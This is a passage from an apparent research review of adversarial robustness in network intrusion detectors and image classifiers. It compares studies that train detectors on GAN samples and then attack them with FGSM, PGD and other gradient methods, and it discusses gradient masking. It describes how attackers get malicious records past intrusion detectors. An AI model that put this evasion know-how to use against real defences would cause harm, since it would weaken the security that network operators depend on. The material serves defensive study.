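Training on GAN samples alone helped a little, but less than it appears from the table. Most of the improvement on BIM came from fewer false alarms on altered normal traffic, while the detection rate on BIM's altered attacks fell from 52.5 to 46.1 percent. The detection rate rose by only 7 to 11 points on FGSM and DeepFool, staying below 54 percent, but it rose from 31.2 to 70.5 percent on JSMA. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on GAN samples alone does not make a detector robust enough, because the samples do not target any specific attack.

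Training on gradient-attack samples alone lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic to 96.3 percent, and adding the GAN's samples brought it back to 99.8 percent.

The 97 to 98 percent figures come from a detector trained on the same four attacks used in the test. The test samples were generated using a substitute for the original detector, so no attack adapted to the hardened one. When Wang and colleagues trained on only one of the four attacks, accuracy was 91 to 93 percent on that attack but 62 to 87 percent on the other three. The protection carried over only partly, even though the attacks are closely related.

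Soltani and colleagues also tested their hardened ensemble on both kinds of sample. On NSL-KDD, it caught 100 percent of the FGSM samples but 87.55 percent of the GAN samples, so one detector's detection rate can be quite different on the two kinds. FGSM is the simplest gradient attack, so the perfect score is little evidence that the ensemble would catch samples from stronger ones.

### One generator for both training and testing

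The easiest way to test a detector trained on generated samples is to make the test samples with the same generator, but this is also the test that makes the detector look best. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (Basuki and Kurniasih, 2026) is an unusually clear example because its results include something close to a control.

They grouped the traffic in CICIDS2017 into eight classes, three of which were rare: botnet traffic, web attacks and infiltration. For each rare class they trained a GAN and generated enough records to bring the class to about 6,000 training samples. They then trained five kinds of detector with and without the extra records. Their main detector was a TabTransformer, a neural network that processes each feature in the context of all the others.

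The extra records improved ordinary detection modestly. They raised the TabTransformer's F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, from 82.96 to 86.50 percent, mostly through gains on web attacks. A random forest scored 96.08 percent without any generated data. Training on the GAN's output made a decision tree much less stable. When Basuki and Kurniasih added a little random noise to benign traffic, the tree trained with GAN samples had a false alarm rate of 49 percent, compared with 11 percent for the tree trained without them.

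To test robustness, they replaced the real test records of a rare class with records from the GAN and calculated how much the F1 score for that class fell:

$$\text{performance drop} = \frac{F1_{\text{clean}} - F1_{\text{generated}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

A drop of 100 percent means that the detector put none of the generated records in the right class. A negative drop means that it did better on generated records than on real ones. The results for the TabTransformer were:

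| Extra training records | Botnet | Web attacks | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From the GAN, for all three classes | −24.75% | −3.80% | −9.80% |
| From the GAN for botnet and web attacks, random noise for infiltration | −24.97% | −0.87% | 100% |

The performance of all five detectors dropped by 100 percent on every class when they were trained without the GAN's records, but did not drop for any detector trained with them. Basuki and Kurniasih present this as a substantial gain in robustness.

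The last row shows how narrow the gain is. In that version, the infiltration class received copies of real records with random noise added, and the detector again failed completely on the GAN's infiltration records. It did well on the two classes for which it had been trained on the GAN's output. Basuki and Kurniasih attribute the failure to the detector never having been trained on that generator's infiltration records. The noise version also had only 500 extra infiltration records, against 6,000, which may have contributed, but that alone would hardly explain the better results on the other two classes.

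Infiltration is also the class on which the GAN failed. The GAN had only 29 real infiltration records to train on, and its output was so far from real infiltration traffic that Basuki and Kurniasih rated the quality "BAD". The detector trained on this output still passed the robustness test because it had learned to recognise the generator's faulty records, but its F1 score on real infiltration fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

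The infiltration result also depends on only seven real infiltration flows in the test set. The published precision and recall imply that the detector caught six of them. A drop of −9.80 percent fits a detector that caught all seven of the generated replacements, so the apparent gain would come from a single flow. The largest negative drop in the study, −337.5 percent for a simpler neural network, is possible only if that network's F1 score on real infiltration was below 0.23.

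Basuki and Kurniasih warn that the simpler network may have memorised the generator's "specific distributional signature". They argue that the TabTransformer's smaller gains reflect real generalisation, but the noise experiment, which tested the TabTransformer, suggests similar memorising.

It is also doubtful that the test measures evasion. The GAN was trained only against its own discriminator, so it was not rewarded for getting past the detector. The test also counts a generated botnet record as a detector failure if the detector labels it a web attack, although that label would still raise an alarm. The 100 percent drops therefore do not show that the records passed as benign.

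Alslman, Alkasassbeh and Abdel-Rahman (2025), in *Breaking and Healing*, also tested a defence on their own GAN attacks, using three detectors for 5G mobile networks. The attacks greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy, and the defence restored most of their performance. Unlike retraining, it reconstructs the altered samples so that the detectors can classify them correctly. The result supports the method against those GANs, but does not show whether it could repair changes made by another attack.

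A same-generator test can catch a mistake in training, because a detector that fails it has not learned even the samples it trained on. A detector that passes is protected against an attacker who reuses an old generator without retraining it, much as MalGAN's retrained forest caught everything until the generator changed. But a high score does not show how the detector would do against a generator that adapts or a different kind of attack. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues find that research on GAN defences relies too much on attacks that do not adapt to the defence, which inflates the reported results. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend repeating their own evaluation with an independent generator or with a standard attack such as FGSM or PGD.

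## Gradient attacks on detectors trained with a GAN

Few researchers have tried a standard gradient attack on a detector trained with a GAN. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend this test but used only their own GAN's records and random noise. An attack on an already hardened detector is called a secondary attack, and it is a stricter test when it uses the detector's own gradients. If the gradients come from another network, the test measures only whether altered samples transfer to the detector, so a detector can pass it and still be easy to attack directly. In Zaro's tests, for example, PGD did far more damage with a network's own gradients than with a substitute's.

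### The NAttack experiment

In *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier* (2020), Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi trained a detector with a GAN, partly to protect it from adversarial examples, and then attacked it using its gradients.

Piplai and colleagues used data from a 2019 competition on recognising suspicious network events. Each record is an alert that a security system had already raised, with 26 features and a label for whether anyone notified the client. They count the notified alerts as attacks and the rest as non-attacks. The detector therefore sorts alerts rather than raw traffic, so evading it means getting a real attack dismissed as a false alarm. The dataset has about six million records, with far fewer attacks than non-attacks.

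The GAN was expected to supply extra attack records to balance the classes and to blur the boundaries that adversarial examples exploit. Suppose every attack in the training data has a value between 0.2 and 0.4 for some feature. The detector may learn exactly that range, and an attacker could then escape detection by moving the value to 0.199. If the training data also contain generated attacks with values outside the range, the detector can't rely on such a sharp boundary.

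The GAN's discriminator is itself the detector. It separates non-attacks from attacks, not real samples from generated ones, and generated records count as attacks. If *D(x)* is the detector's estimate of the probability that *x* is an attack, and *G(z)* is a record that the generator makes from its input *z*, the loss that Piplai and colleagues describe is:

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{non-attack } x}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log D(G(z))\big]$$

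The generator is trained to lower log *D*(*G*(*z*)), as MalGAN's is, so it learns to produce records that the detector classifies as non-attacks. The two networks train together, so the generator keeps adjusting to the current detector instead of supplying a fixed batch of samples.

Piplai and colleagues write that the generator learns the distribution of the attack data, but its loss rewards only records that the detector passes, whether or not they resemble real attacks. The easiest way for the generator to reduce this loss is to produce records that look like non-attacks. Each training batch had 20 generated records and 30 real ones, with equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks. If the generated records count as attacks, only five of the 25 attacks in a batch were real.

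After training, the detector's F1 score on attacks was 90 percent in one set of runs and 88 percent in the other. One set used portions of 500,000 records and the other used the whole dataset, but the paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which score belongs to which set. The scores cover generated records as well as real attacks from the test data, so they partly measure how well the detector recognises its own generator's output. Its performance on real attacks alone is unknown.

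### The attack and its results

Piplai and colleagues then applied 500 small FGSM steps to each of 1,000 records labelled as attacks. Each step moved every feature by 0.00005 in the direction that brought the detector's output closer to "non-attack". They give the largest possible change to a feature as 0.0025, but 500 steps of 0.00005 come to 0.025, ten times as much. Unless the step size or the number of steps is a misprint, the attack was larger than they state. A change of 0.025 is still small, at 1.25 percent of the features' range of −1 to 1.

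The printed formulas for the detector's loss and the attack step also have signs that would produce the opposite of what the text describes. The reported scores are consistent with the text.

The attack succeeded on 96 percent of the records. Piplai and colleagues then tested whether a defender could stop it by protecting the most influential features. They ranked the features by gradient size, which shows how strongly each one affects the output, and froze the top ones. The success rate fell to 72 percent with one feature frozen, 60 percent with two and 41 percent with three.

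They regard 41 percent as still too high for an intrusion detector, which is reasonable. But the drop is large, given that the attack could still change 23 of the 26 features, so the detector evidently relied heavily on a few inputs. A larger budget might have made up for the frozen features, as it did when NIDSGAN had to obey its constraints, but they tested only one budget.

The 96 percent figure is probably a little too high. Piplai and colleagues define success as the share of records whose label changed. The detector's recall on attacks was 91 or 92 percent, so it should have already missed 8 or 9 percent of a random selection, leaving at most about 92 percent of the labels to change. Either the count includes attacks that the detector already missed, or the 1,000 records were easier for it to classify than the test data. They may have come from its training data, since Piplai and colleagues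 do not say they were held out. The calculation is rough because the recall also covers generated records, but a correction of a few points would not alter the conclusion.

### How far the NAttack result goes

The result shows that training a detector as a GAN's discriminator is not enough to protect it from small gradient-based changes to its inputs. The attacker had full access to the detector, which is the right test because a defence meant to make a detector robust should hold even when the attacker knows its parameters.

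Piplai and colleagues did not attack a detector trained without the GAN, so their experiment can't show whether the GAN made the detector harder or easier to attack, or made no difference. They mention that F1 scores for attacks were much lower without the GAN, but they give no figures, and those scores are for unaltered records. A 96 percent attack success rate would mean the GAN had made the detector harder to attack if attacks with the same budget succeeded 100 percent of the time against an ordinary detector, but easier to attack if they succeeded only 70 percent of the time.

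A fair comparison would use two detectors with the same design and the same real data, one trained with the GAN and the other with its classes balanced by repeating real attacks. It would attack each detector using that detector's own gradients at several perturbation budgets, with random changes of the same size as a control. Wang and colleagues came closest to this in *Def-IDS*, which included an unhardened detector for comparison, but they took their gradients from a substitute model.

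Later papers sometimes read too much into the NAttack result. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, cites it as finding that adversarial training "was not highly effective for GAN-based models under FGSM attacks". The experiment had no baseline, so it cannot measure how effective the training was. The detector also never trained on worst-case perturbations, so the result is little evidence about adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues use the term.

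It is also unclear whether anyone could produce the altered records. Piplai and colleagues acknowledge that changing a feature of a network event is harder than changing a pixel, and they present freezing features as a way to leave sensitive ones unchanged. But they chose which features to freeze by their influence on the detector, not by whether an attacker could change them. The dataset's columns include the category of the alert, which cannot shift by 1 percent of its range. Security software also fills in an alert's fields, so an attacker could influence many of them only indirectly. The 96 percent figure therefore measures how sensitive the detector is to its inputs on one dataset, not how often a real attacker would succeed.

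### Gradients from another network

Two other studies report gradient attacks on detectors trained with a GAN, but made the altered samples on a different model.

Gayathri, Sajjanhar and Xiang (2022), in *Hybrid Deep Learning Model using SPCAGAN Augmentation for Insider Threat Analysis*, studied insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who misuse their access. They used two sets of simulated activity logs, from organisations with 1,000 and 2,000 employees. Each record summarises a user's activity, such as logons, emails and file access, and fewer than 0.3 percent of the records in either set are malicious. Their GAN, SPCAGAN, generates extra malicious records of each type. An added term in its loss rewards records whose main directions of variation match those of the real data. The loss has no term for evading a detector, so the generated records serve to balance the training data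 rather than to harden the detector, although the researchers also expected them to improve robustness.

For the robustness test, they trained a separate neural network, used FGSM and DeepFool on it to generate altered records, and mixed these into the test data. They call the attacks white-box, although the gradients came from this separate network rather than from the detectors under test. The table gives the F-scores, out of 1, of four detectors trained with SPCAGAN's records. The hybrid detector combines two neural networks with a final part that estimates its own uncertainty.

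| Detector | 1,000 employees: unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | 2,000 employees: unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional network | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble of both | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

DeepFool did more damage than FGSM in only four of the eight cases, and FGSM lowered the hybrid's score from 0.92 to 0.52 on the larger organisation. These scores don't support Gayathri and colleagues' conclusion that their models resisted FGSM better than DeepFool. They also compare detectors trained on original data with those trained on SPCAGAN's output, but they publish results under attack only for the SPCAGAN detectors.

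These numbers deserve little weight for other reasons too. The paper states that the altered records received random labels, so a low score could reflect wrong labels as much as wrong predictions. The hybrid's five published measures (precision, recall, F-score and two measures of agreement) all differ between FGSM and DeepFool by exactly 0.0340 on the smaller organisation and exactly 0.0512 on the larger one, which is very unlikely for five separate measures. One row for the ensemble under FGSM also matches, to four decimal places, the unattacked result of a different detector trained with a different GAN. Some of the table is probably wrong, so the study is weak evidence in either direction.

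Soltani and colleagues hardened their detector with GAN and FGSM samples. In its first layer, seven ordinary models, including decision trees and a nearest-neighbour model, classify each record, and a logistic regression combines their predictions. Records classified as benign go to the second layer, an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce benign traffic. If the autoencoder reproduces a record badly, the detector classifies it as malicious.

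Soltani and colleagues computed the FGSM samples on a separate three-layer neural network. The hardened detector's perfect score on NSL-KDD therefore came on samples that were not computed against it, and it had trained on samples from the same method. They also describe a cross-test, in which a detector trained on one kind of sample is tested on the other, but they report no separate results for it.

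The FGSM attack was also very mild, and on NSL-KDD it barely affected even detectors with no hardening. The F1 score of an unhardened neural network fell from 78.90 to 78.78 percent, and three of the seven unhardened detectors scored higher on the FGSM data than on the unaltered data. The paper gives no value for ε, so it is hard to tell whether the budget was tiny or the samples transferred poorly. Gradient attacks can do much more damage. A 2026 review, *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, cites a neural network detector whose accuracy fell from 98.11 percent to 54 percent under FGSM and 36 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label.

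Soltani and colleagues measured the effects of the autoencoder and the adversarial samples separately and together. On NSL-KDD, the seven combined models had a detection rate of 72.42 percent when trained on the original data alone. Adding the autoencoder raised the rate to 77.80 percent, adding adversarial samples alone raised it to 90.29 percent, and adding both raised it to 92.99 percent. The gain from the adversarial samples is large, but the paper is inconsistent about what these rates measure. Its discussion describes them as detection rates for adversarial attacks, while its conclusion reports nearly the same figures for unmodified data.

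The autoencoder may also raise many false alarms. Soltani and colleagues set its threshold so that 5 percent of the records in a validation set would exceed it. If that set contained only benign traffic, as the autoencoder's training data did, this layer alone would flag about one benign record in twenty.

FGSM and PGD cannot run directly on the whole detector because it contains decision trees. *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*, published in 2026, therefore treats FGSM and PGD results on tree-based detectors as results from surrogates. A harder test would have to generate its samples on a surrogate of the hardened detector itself or search for evasive records using only the detector's score, and Soltani and colleagues did neither.

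### Detectors trained on both kinds of sample

In *Enhanced cybersecurity threat detection using novel tri-metaheuristic loss functions*, Khalil, Elrefaiy and colleagues (2026) report by far the best results under strong attacks. They built a GAN that generates network records for training and tested several detectors with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of their detectors, a transformer, after four kinds of training. The transformer's accuracy on unaltered records matches their results for NSL-KDD. "Standard" means conventional ways of creating extra samples, such as interpolating between real ones.

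| Training | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.23 | 61.23 | 58.34 | 54.67 |
| Standard extra samples | 88.67 | 70.45 | 67.89 | 64.23 |
| Adversarial training | 86.45 | 78.34 | 75.67 | 72.45 |
| Their full system | 98.73 | 95.67 | 94.23 | 92.78 |

Half of the full system's training used GAN-generated attacks that had been altered with FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, within a perturbation budget that rose to 0.3. The detector was therefore tested against the same gradient attacks it had trained on, at the same budget, and the table doesn't separate the GAN's contribution from that of the gradient-altered samples.

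Another comparison in the paper allows a rough estimate of how much the GAN contributed. Khalil and colleagues report that their system's "robust accuracy" was 22.1 points higher than that of a detector trained with a standard Wasserstein GAN. If "robust accuracy" means the average over the attacks, which was 96.11 percent for their system, the Wasserstein GAN's detector scored about 74 percent. The detector trained on the original data averaged 62.67 percent, and adversarial training reached 77.83 percent. Generated samples alone would then have helped noticeably, about as much as adversarial training. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding of a partial gain, but the paper doesn't state that "robust accuracy" is this average.

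The figures also conflict with one another. The text gives 78.34 percent as the accuracy of models trained only on clean data, while the table gives that number for adversarial training and a much lower one for the original data. The published average is 96.11 percent, but the four scores it should summarise average 95.14. Khalil and colleagues list a fourth attack, AutoAttack, in their account of computing time but leave it out of their table of results under attack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes one needing no gradients, which would help to show whether PGD failed because the detector was robust or because its gradients were misleading.

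The size of the permitted change is another reason for caution. Khalil and colleagues rescaled features to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 allows each to move by 30 percent of its range, 24 times the relative change that defeated the NAttack detector. Losing only 4.5 points under PGD at that budget would be a remarkable advance, and the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

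The review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* describes another such system, AuxAtWGAN, which combines a Wasserstein GAN with adversarial training. Its developers tested it against FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. According to the review, adversarial training improved the system's robustness, and only a few studies of intrusion detection for industrial devices test robustness rigorously.

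Alatawi's own experiments show that a detector can do well on such tests without a GAN. Alatawi altered records with eight attack methods, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, all applied to one surrogate neural network, and tested fifteen detectors on them. On average, the detectors classified 41 percent of the altered attack records as normal. Alatawi then trained an ensemble of decision trees to sort records into three classes: normal, attack and adversarial. The ensemble classified only 3 percent of the altered attack records as normal. But the training and test samples came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate, so the ensemble may have learned to recognise the traces these methods leave. Testing a detector on output from the generator that trained it has the same weakness. Alatawi limits the claim to this transfer setting and to changes in feature vectors.

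### The results compared

The table lists the secondary attacks on GAN-trained detectors, with Alatawi's ensemble for comparison.

| Study | Training data beyond the original records | Attack | Source of the gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piplai and colleagues | GAN samples | FGSM in 500 small steps | The detector itself | 96% attack success; 41% with three features frozen |
| Wang and colleagues | GAN samples | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA | A substitute for the unhardened detector | 60–71% accuracy, against 33–43% without hardening |
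| Gayathri and colleagues | GAN samples | FGSM, DeepFool | A separate network | F-scores of 0.23–0.67, against 0.54–0.92 on unaltered data |
| Soltani and colleagues | GAN and FGSM samples | FGSM | A separate network | 100% detection on NSL-KDD |
| Khalil and colleagues | GAN samples, altered by gradient attacks | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | Apparently the detector itself | 93–98% accuracy for the transformer |
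| Alatawi | Samples from eight attacks, no GAN | The same eight attacks | A separate network | 3% attack success |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked by their numbers, but the results do split by training data. Every detector with a high score had trained on samples from the attacks it was tested against, and every detector trained only on GAN samples did badly, even when the gradients came from another network. The GAN-only detector attacked with its own gradients failed almost completely, at the smallest of the perturbation budgets that can be compared.

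## Why training on generated samples does not stop gradient attacks

Piplai and colleagues got 96 percent of attack records past a GAN-trained detector by following its gradients. No study of detectors isolates the cause, but mathematics and experiments on image classifiers support five explanations, which can all be true at once.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The two kinds of training minimise different quantities. For malicious samples, leaving out the ordinary loss on unaltered data, they are:

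$$\text{generated samples:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P_G}\big[L(\theta, x', \text{malicious})\big]$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, \text{malicious})\Big]$$

*P<sub>G</sub>* is the distribution of the generator's output, and *S* is the set of changes within the budget. The first loss is an average over *P<sub>G</sub>*. The second uses the most damaging change in *S* for each sample, then averages over the samples.

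Suppose the generator's changes all stay inside *S*. An average can never exceed a maximum, so a detector with a low worst-case loss must also have a low average loss on the generated samples. But a low average loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. If the generator produces some evasive record once in a million draws, that record adds almost nothing to the average, yet an attacker who finds it can use it every time. This proof holds for any model, but it does not cover generators that go outside *S*, as IDSGAN's does when it moves a feature across its whole range.

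A linear detector shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it has 26 features, as in Piplai and colleagues' data, with weights of size 4, and each feature changes by 0.025, the total of their 500 steps. The detector turns its score *s* into a probability of attack, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and gives one attack record a probability of 90 percent, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2. Each feature's change moves the score up or down by 4 × 0.025 = 0.1.

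If the signs of the 26 changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically 0.1 × √26, or about 0.5. An attacker who follows the gradient makes all 26 changes push the same way, for a total of 2.6.

| Change to the record | Fall in score | Probability of attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Random signs, typical unfavourable draw | 0.5 | 84% | 0.17 |
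| Gradient signs | 2.6 | 40% | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 50 percent, only the last record evades detection. Random signs would do the same only if at least 24 of the 26 pointed the right way, which happens about once in 190,000 draws. Averaged over all random draws, the loss is about 0.12, hardly more than on the unaltered record. Training on such samples therefore barely changes the detector's weights.

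Worst-case training gives it a strong reason. For this kind of model, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the worst-case loss exactly. On a malicious sample it is:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \,-\, s}\big)$$

The loss includes the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the detector can lower its loss by relying less on large weights. After ordinary training, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate misclassified 99 percent of FGSM images with a perturbation budget of 0.25.

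The example is limited because a GAN's output is not random noise, and because the worst direction in a linear detector is the same for every malicious sample, so a generator trained against that detector could learn it.

Real networks are also less linear than the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The example's figures are therefore only a rough guide for real networks, although the inequality between average and maximum still holds.

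### Changes the generator never makes

Some gaps in a generator's output come from its design. The generator in *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier* has four layers, with 4, 16, 16 and 26 neurons. It computes every sample from the four values in its first layer, so its output covers at most a four-dimensional surface in the 26-dimensional feature space, while a gradient attack can move a record in all 26 dimensions.

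Restricting which features the generator may change also leaves gaps in the training data. IDSGAN's generator for denial-of-service attacks alters 23 of 41 features, so the training attacks include no changes to the other 18. A test that allows changes to a different set of features therefore includes attacks the training did not cover. Mode collapse narrows the output further, and neither MalGAN's nor IDSGAN's loss rewards variety.

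Work on images suggests that a classifier can be fooled by changing an input in many different directions. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) took 500 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes at right angles to one another that would each fool it. They found more than 50 for 30 percent of the photographs. A generator that has learned only a few of these directions leaves the others open to attack. However, a photograph has far more inputs than a network record, so the count does not carry over to detectors.

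That these gaps cause the failures is an inference. A detector can generalise beyond its training samples, and GADoT's detector coped with combinations of changes that it had seen only one at a time. Baytaş and Deb (2021) argue in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* that gradient attacks also lack variety, because they tend to push inputs in similar directions to the edge of the budget. Training on PGD samples works better than that criticism would suggest, probably because the samples are strong and PGD recalculates them for the current model.

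### A fixed training set and an attacker who adapts

A gradient attack uses the finished detector's parameters, but in most generated-sample training the GAN makes its samples before those parameters exist. Training on the samples changes the parameters, and so changes which modification to each input is most damaging. MalGAN recovered after each of ten retrainings for much the same reason, although it adapted using the detector's labels rather than its gradients.

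Two experiments on images come close to measuring the effect. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One defence trained a network on adversarial examples computed on another network, and also on single-step attacks. Under attack with a budget of 0.015, this network's accuracy was about 15 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for training on freshly calculated PGD examples. We cannot attribute the whole gap to the fixed examples, because the network's other training attacks were also weaker than PGD.

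The other experiment tests Tramèr and colleagues' own defence, ensemble adversarial training. They trained each network on adversarial examples computed against it and against several other networks whose parameters stayed fixed. The best network misclassified 20.2 percent of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 27.0 percent under the worst attack transferred from networks not used in its training. The same design without any defence misclassified 44.4 percent under transferred attacks.

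White-box attacks still worked against the ensemble-trained networks. When the attacker took several gradient steps, or a small random step followed by a gradient step, these networks did about as badly as networks trained only on their own single-step examples. Training on fixed samples from other models protected well against attackers who also relied on other models, but did little against attackers who used the network's own gradients. The same would probably hold for a detector trained on a GAN's output, though this is an inference.

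### Hidden gradients

A defence can also make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients may be zero, random or misleading, so FGSM and PGD fail, but other attacks still find those inputs.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

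The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which, unlike the detectors above, leaves the classifier's training unchanged. It trains a generator on real images. When an image arrives, it searches for the generator output closest to that image and classifies the output instead. The search is meant to remove an attacker's changes, because the generator produces only realistic images. Its developers had attacked it with no limit on the size of the change, and at most 30 percent of their attempts succeeded. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues suspected that the search was making the gradients unreliable.

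"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar output from a GAN's generator before classifying it. The paper showed that the generator's own outputs include images of handwritten digits that fool the classifier. On average, reaching one took a change only 1.46 times as large as the change needed to fool the undefended classifier. These images would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the nearest output. The real search is imprecise and alters them slightly, so this first attack failed. A second attack replaced the search with a simpler function when calculating gradients, and succeeded 45 percent of the time. Defense-GAN was weakened but not fully broken, and its remaining robustness came partly from the search's errors.

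A model can also learn to mask its gradients during training. Tramèr and colleagues explain that single-step adversarial training can reach the same low loss in two very different ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each input that a single gradient step no longer finds a damaging change. They compared an ordinary image network with one trained on single-step attacks. The table gives error rates in percent at the same budget.

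| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One gradient step on a different network, then transferred | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The hardened network's error rate was higher on attacks transferred from another network than on attacks made with its own gradients, which should not happen if those gradients are informative. A small random step escaped the sharp curvature and more than doubled the error rate. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) also found that such networks only appear robust, and proposed extra loss terms to reduce the gradient masking.

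Tramèr and colleagues warn that training against an adversarial generator could end similarly, with the generator or the classifier overpowering the other, though this remains a conjecture for detectors. GADoT's developers kept their GAN separate from the detector because of a related concern.

Masking cannot explain the NAttack result, because there the gradients led straight to evasive records. It is a concern for detectors that pass gradient tests. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

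- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds evasive inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the attacker's success, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100 percent.

These checks would be most useful for results such as Khalil and colleagues' high scores at a very large budget.

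### Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another

Even a detector that withstands its training attacks may fail against a different kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that, for some data, robustness to small changes in every feature rules out robustness to large changes in a few features.

Their data have two classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other in 95 percent of samples. Each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.2 for the first class and −0.2 for the second, but is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.

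- A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time. Changing every feature by 0.4 does not flip the strong feature's sign, so the classifier is unaffected. Changing that one feature by 2 makes it wrong every time.
- A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 98 percent of the time. Changing one feature by 2 hardly affects the sum, and the classifier is still right about 96 percent of the time. Changing every weak feature by 0.4 reverses the average sum, and it is then right only about 2 percent of the time.

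Combining the two classifiers does not help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on these data, every possible classifier has an average error rate of at least 50 percent across the two attacks, which is no better than always guessing the same class. They note that their data are much simpler than real data, so the proof shows that such conflicts can exist but not that they occur in every application.

They did find a milder conflict in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to every pixel kept 71.0 percent accuracy under that attack, but only 16.4 percent when the attacker could choose between that attack and larger changes to fewer pixels. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised this to 61.1 percent. Without the conflict, 66.2 percent would have been possible.

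On handwritten digits, a network trained against three kinds of change at once reached only about 50 percent accuracy against them, partly because of gradient masking. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This protects against small changes, but it also leaves the gradient at zero for an attacker who could push a few pixels well past the threshold. Gradient masking can therefore arise even when the training attack is as strong as PGD.

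Later work has tried to reduce the conflict. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) builds a single PGD attack that chooses among several kinds of change at each step. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training on each of 21 attacks affects robustness to the others, starting from a network already hardened against small changes to every pixel. Training on small, bounded changes helped against most "semantic" attacks, which include natural image corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks tended to weaken the network against small, bounded changes.

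Many GANs for network traffic make large changes to some features and leave the rest alone, while FGSM and PGD make small changes to nearly all of them. These two kinds of change resemble the opposing attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's proof. In the GADoT study, FGSM training gave no protection against replaced header flags. Training on large changes may likewise fail against small ones, but nobody has isolated that effect in a detector.

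### Generators against gradients on images

Image researchers have tested generators as a replacement for PGD in adversarial training. This setup is closer to worst-case training than most detector studies are, because the perturbations stay within a budget and the generator trains together with the classifier, so the samples change as the classifier does. If generated samples were as good as gradient-based ones, these experiments should show it.

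Baytaş and Deb compared several methods on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. Their own generator receives only random noise, whereas the earlier generators of Jiang and colleagues and Jang and colleagues received the image and, in most versions, the classifier's gradient. The table gives accuracy in percent. AdvGAN is a generator-based attack that Baytaş and Deb trained separately against each network they tested with it.

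| Training method | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25 | 45.91 | 45.29 | 46.54 | 84.98 |
| Baytaş and Deb's generator | 94.17 | 57.50 | 48.62 | 27.54 | 72.44 |
| Jiang and colleagues' generator | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | – |
| Jang and colleagues' generator | 78.91 | – | 38.39 | 37.75 | – |

The PGD-trained network's accuracy barely changed from one attack to another. The network trained with Baytaş and Deb's generator scored higher on unaltered images and against 20-step PGD, but its accuracy kept falling as the attacks got stronger and ended at 27.54 percent. When accuracy is still falling with more steps, the true worst case is probably even lower.

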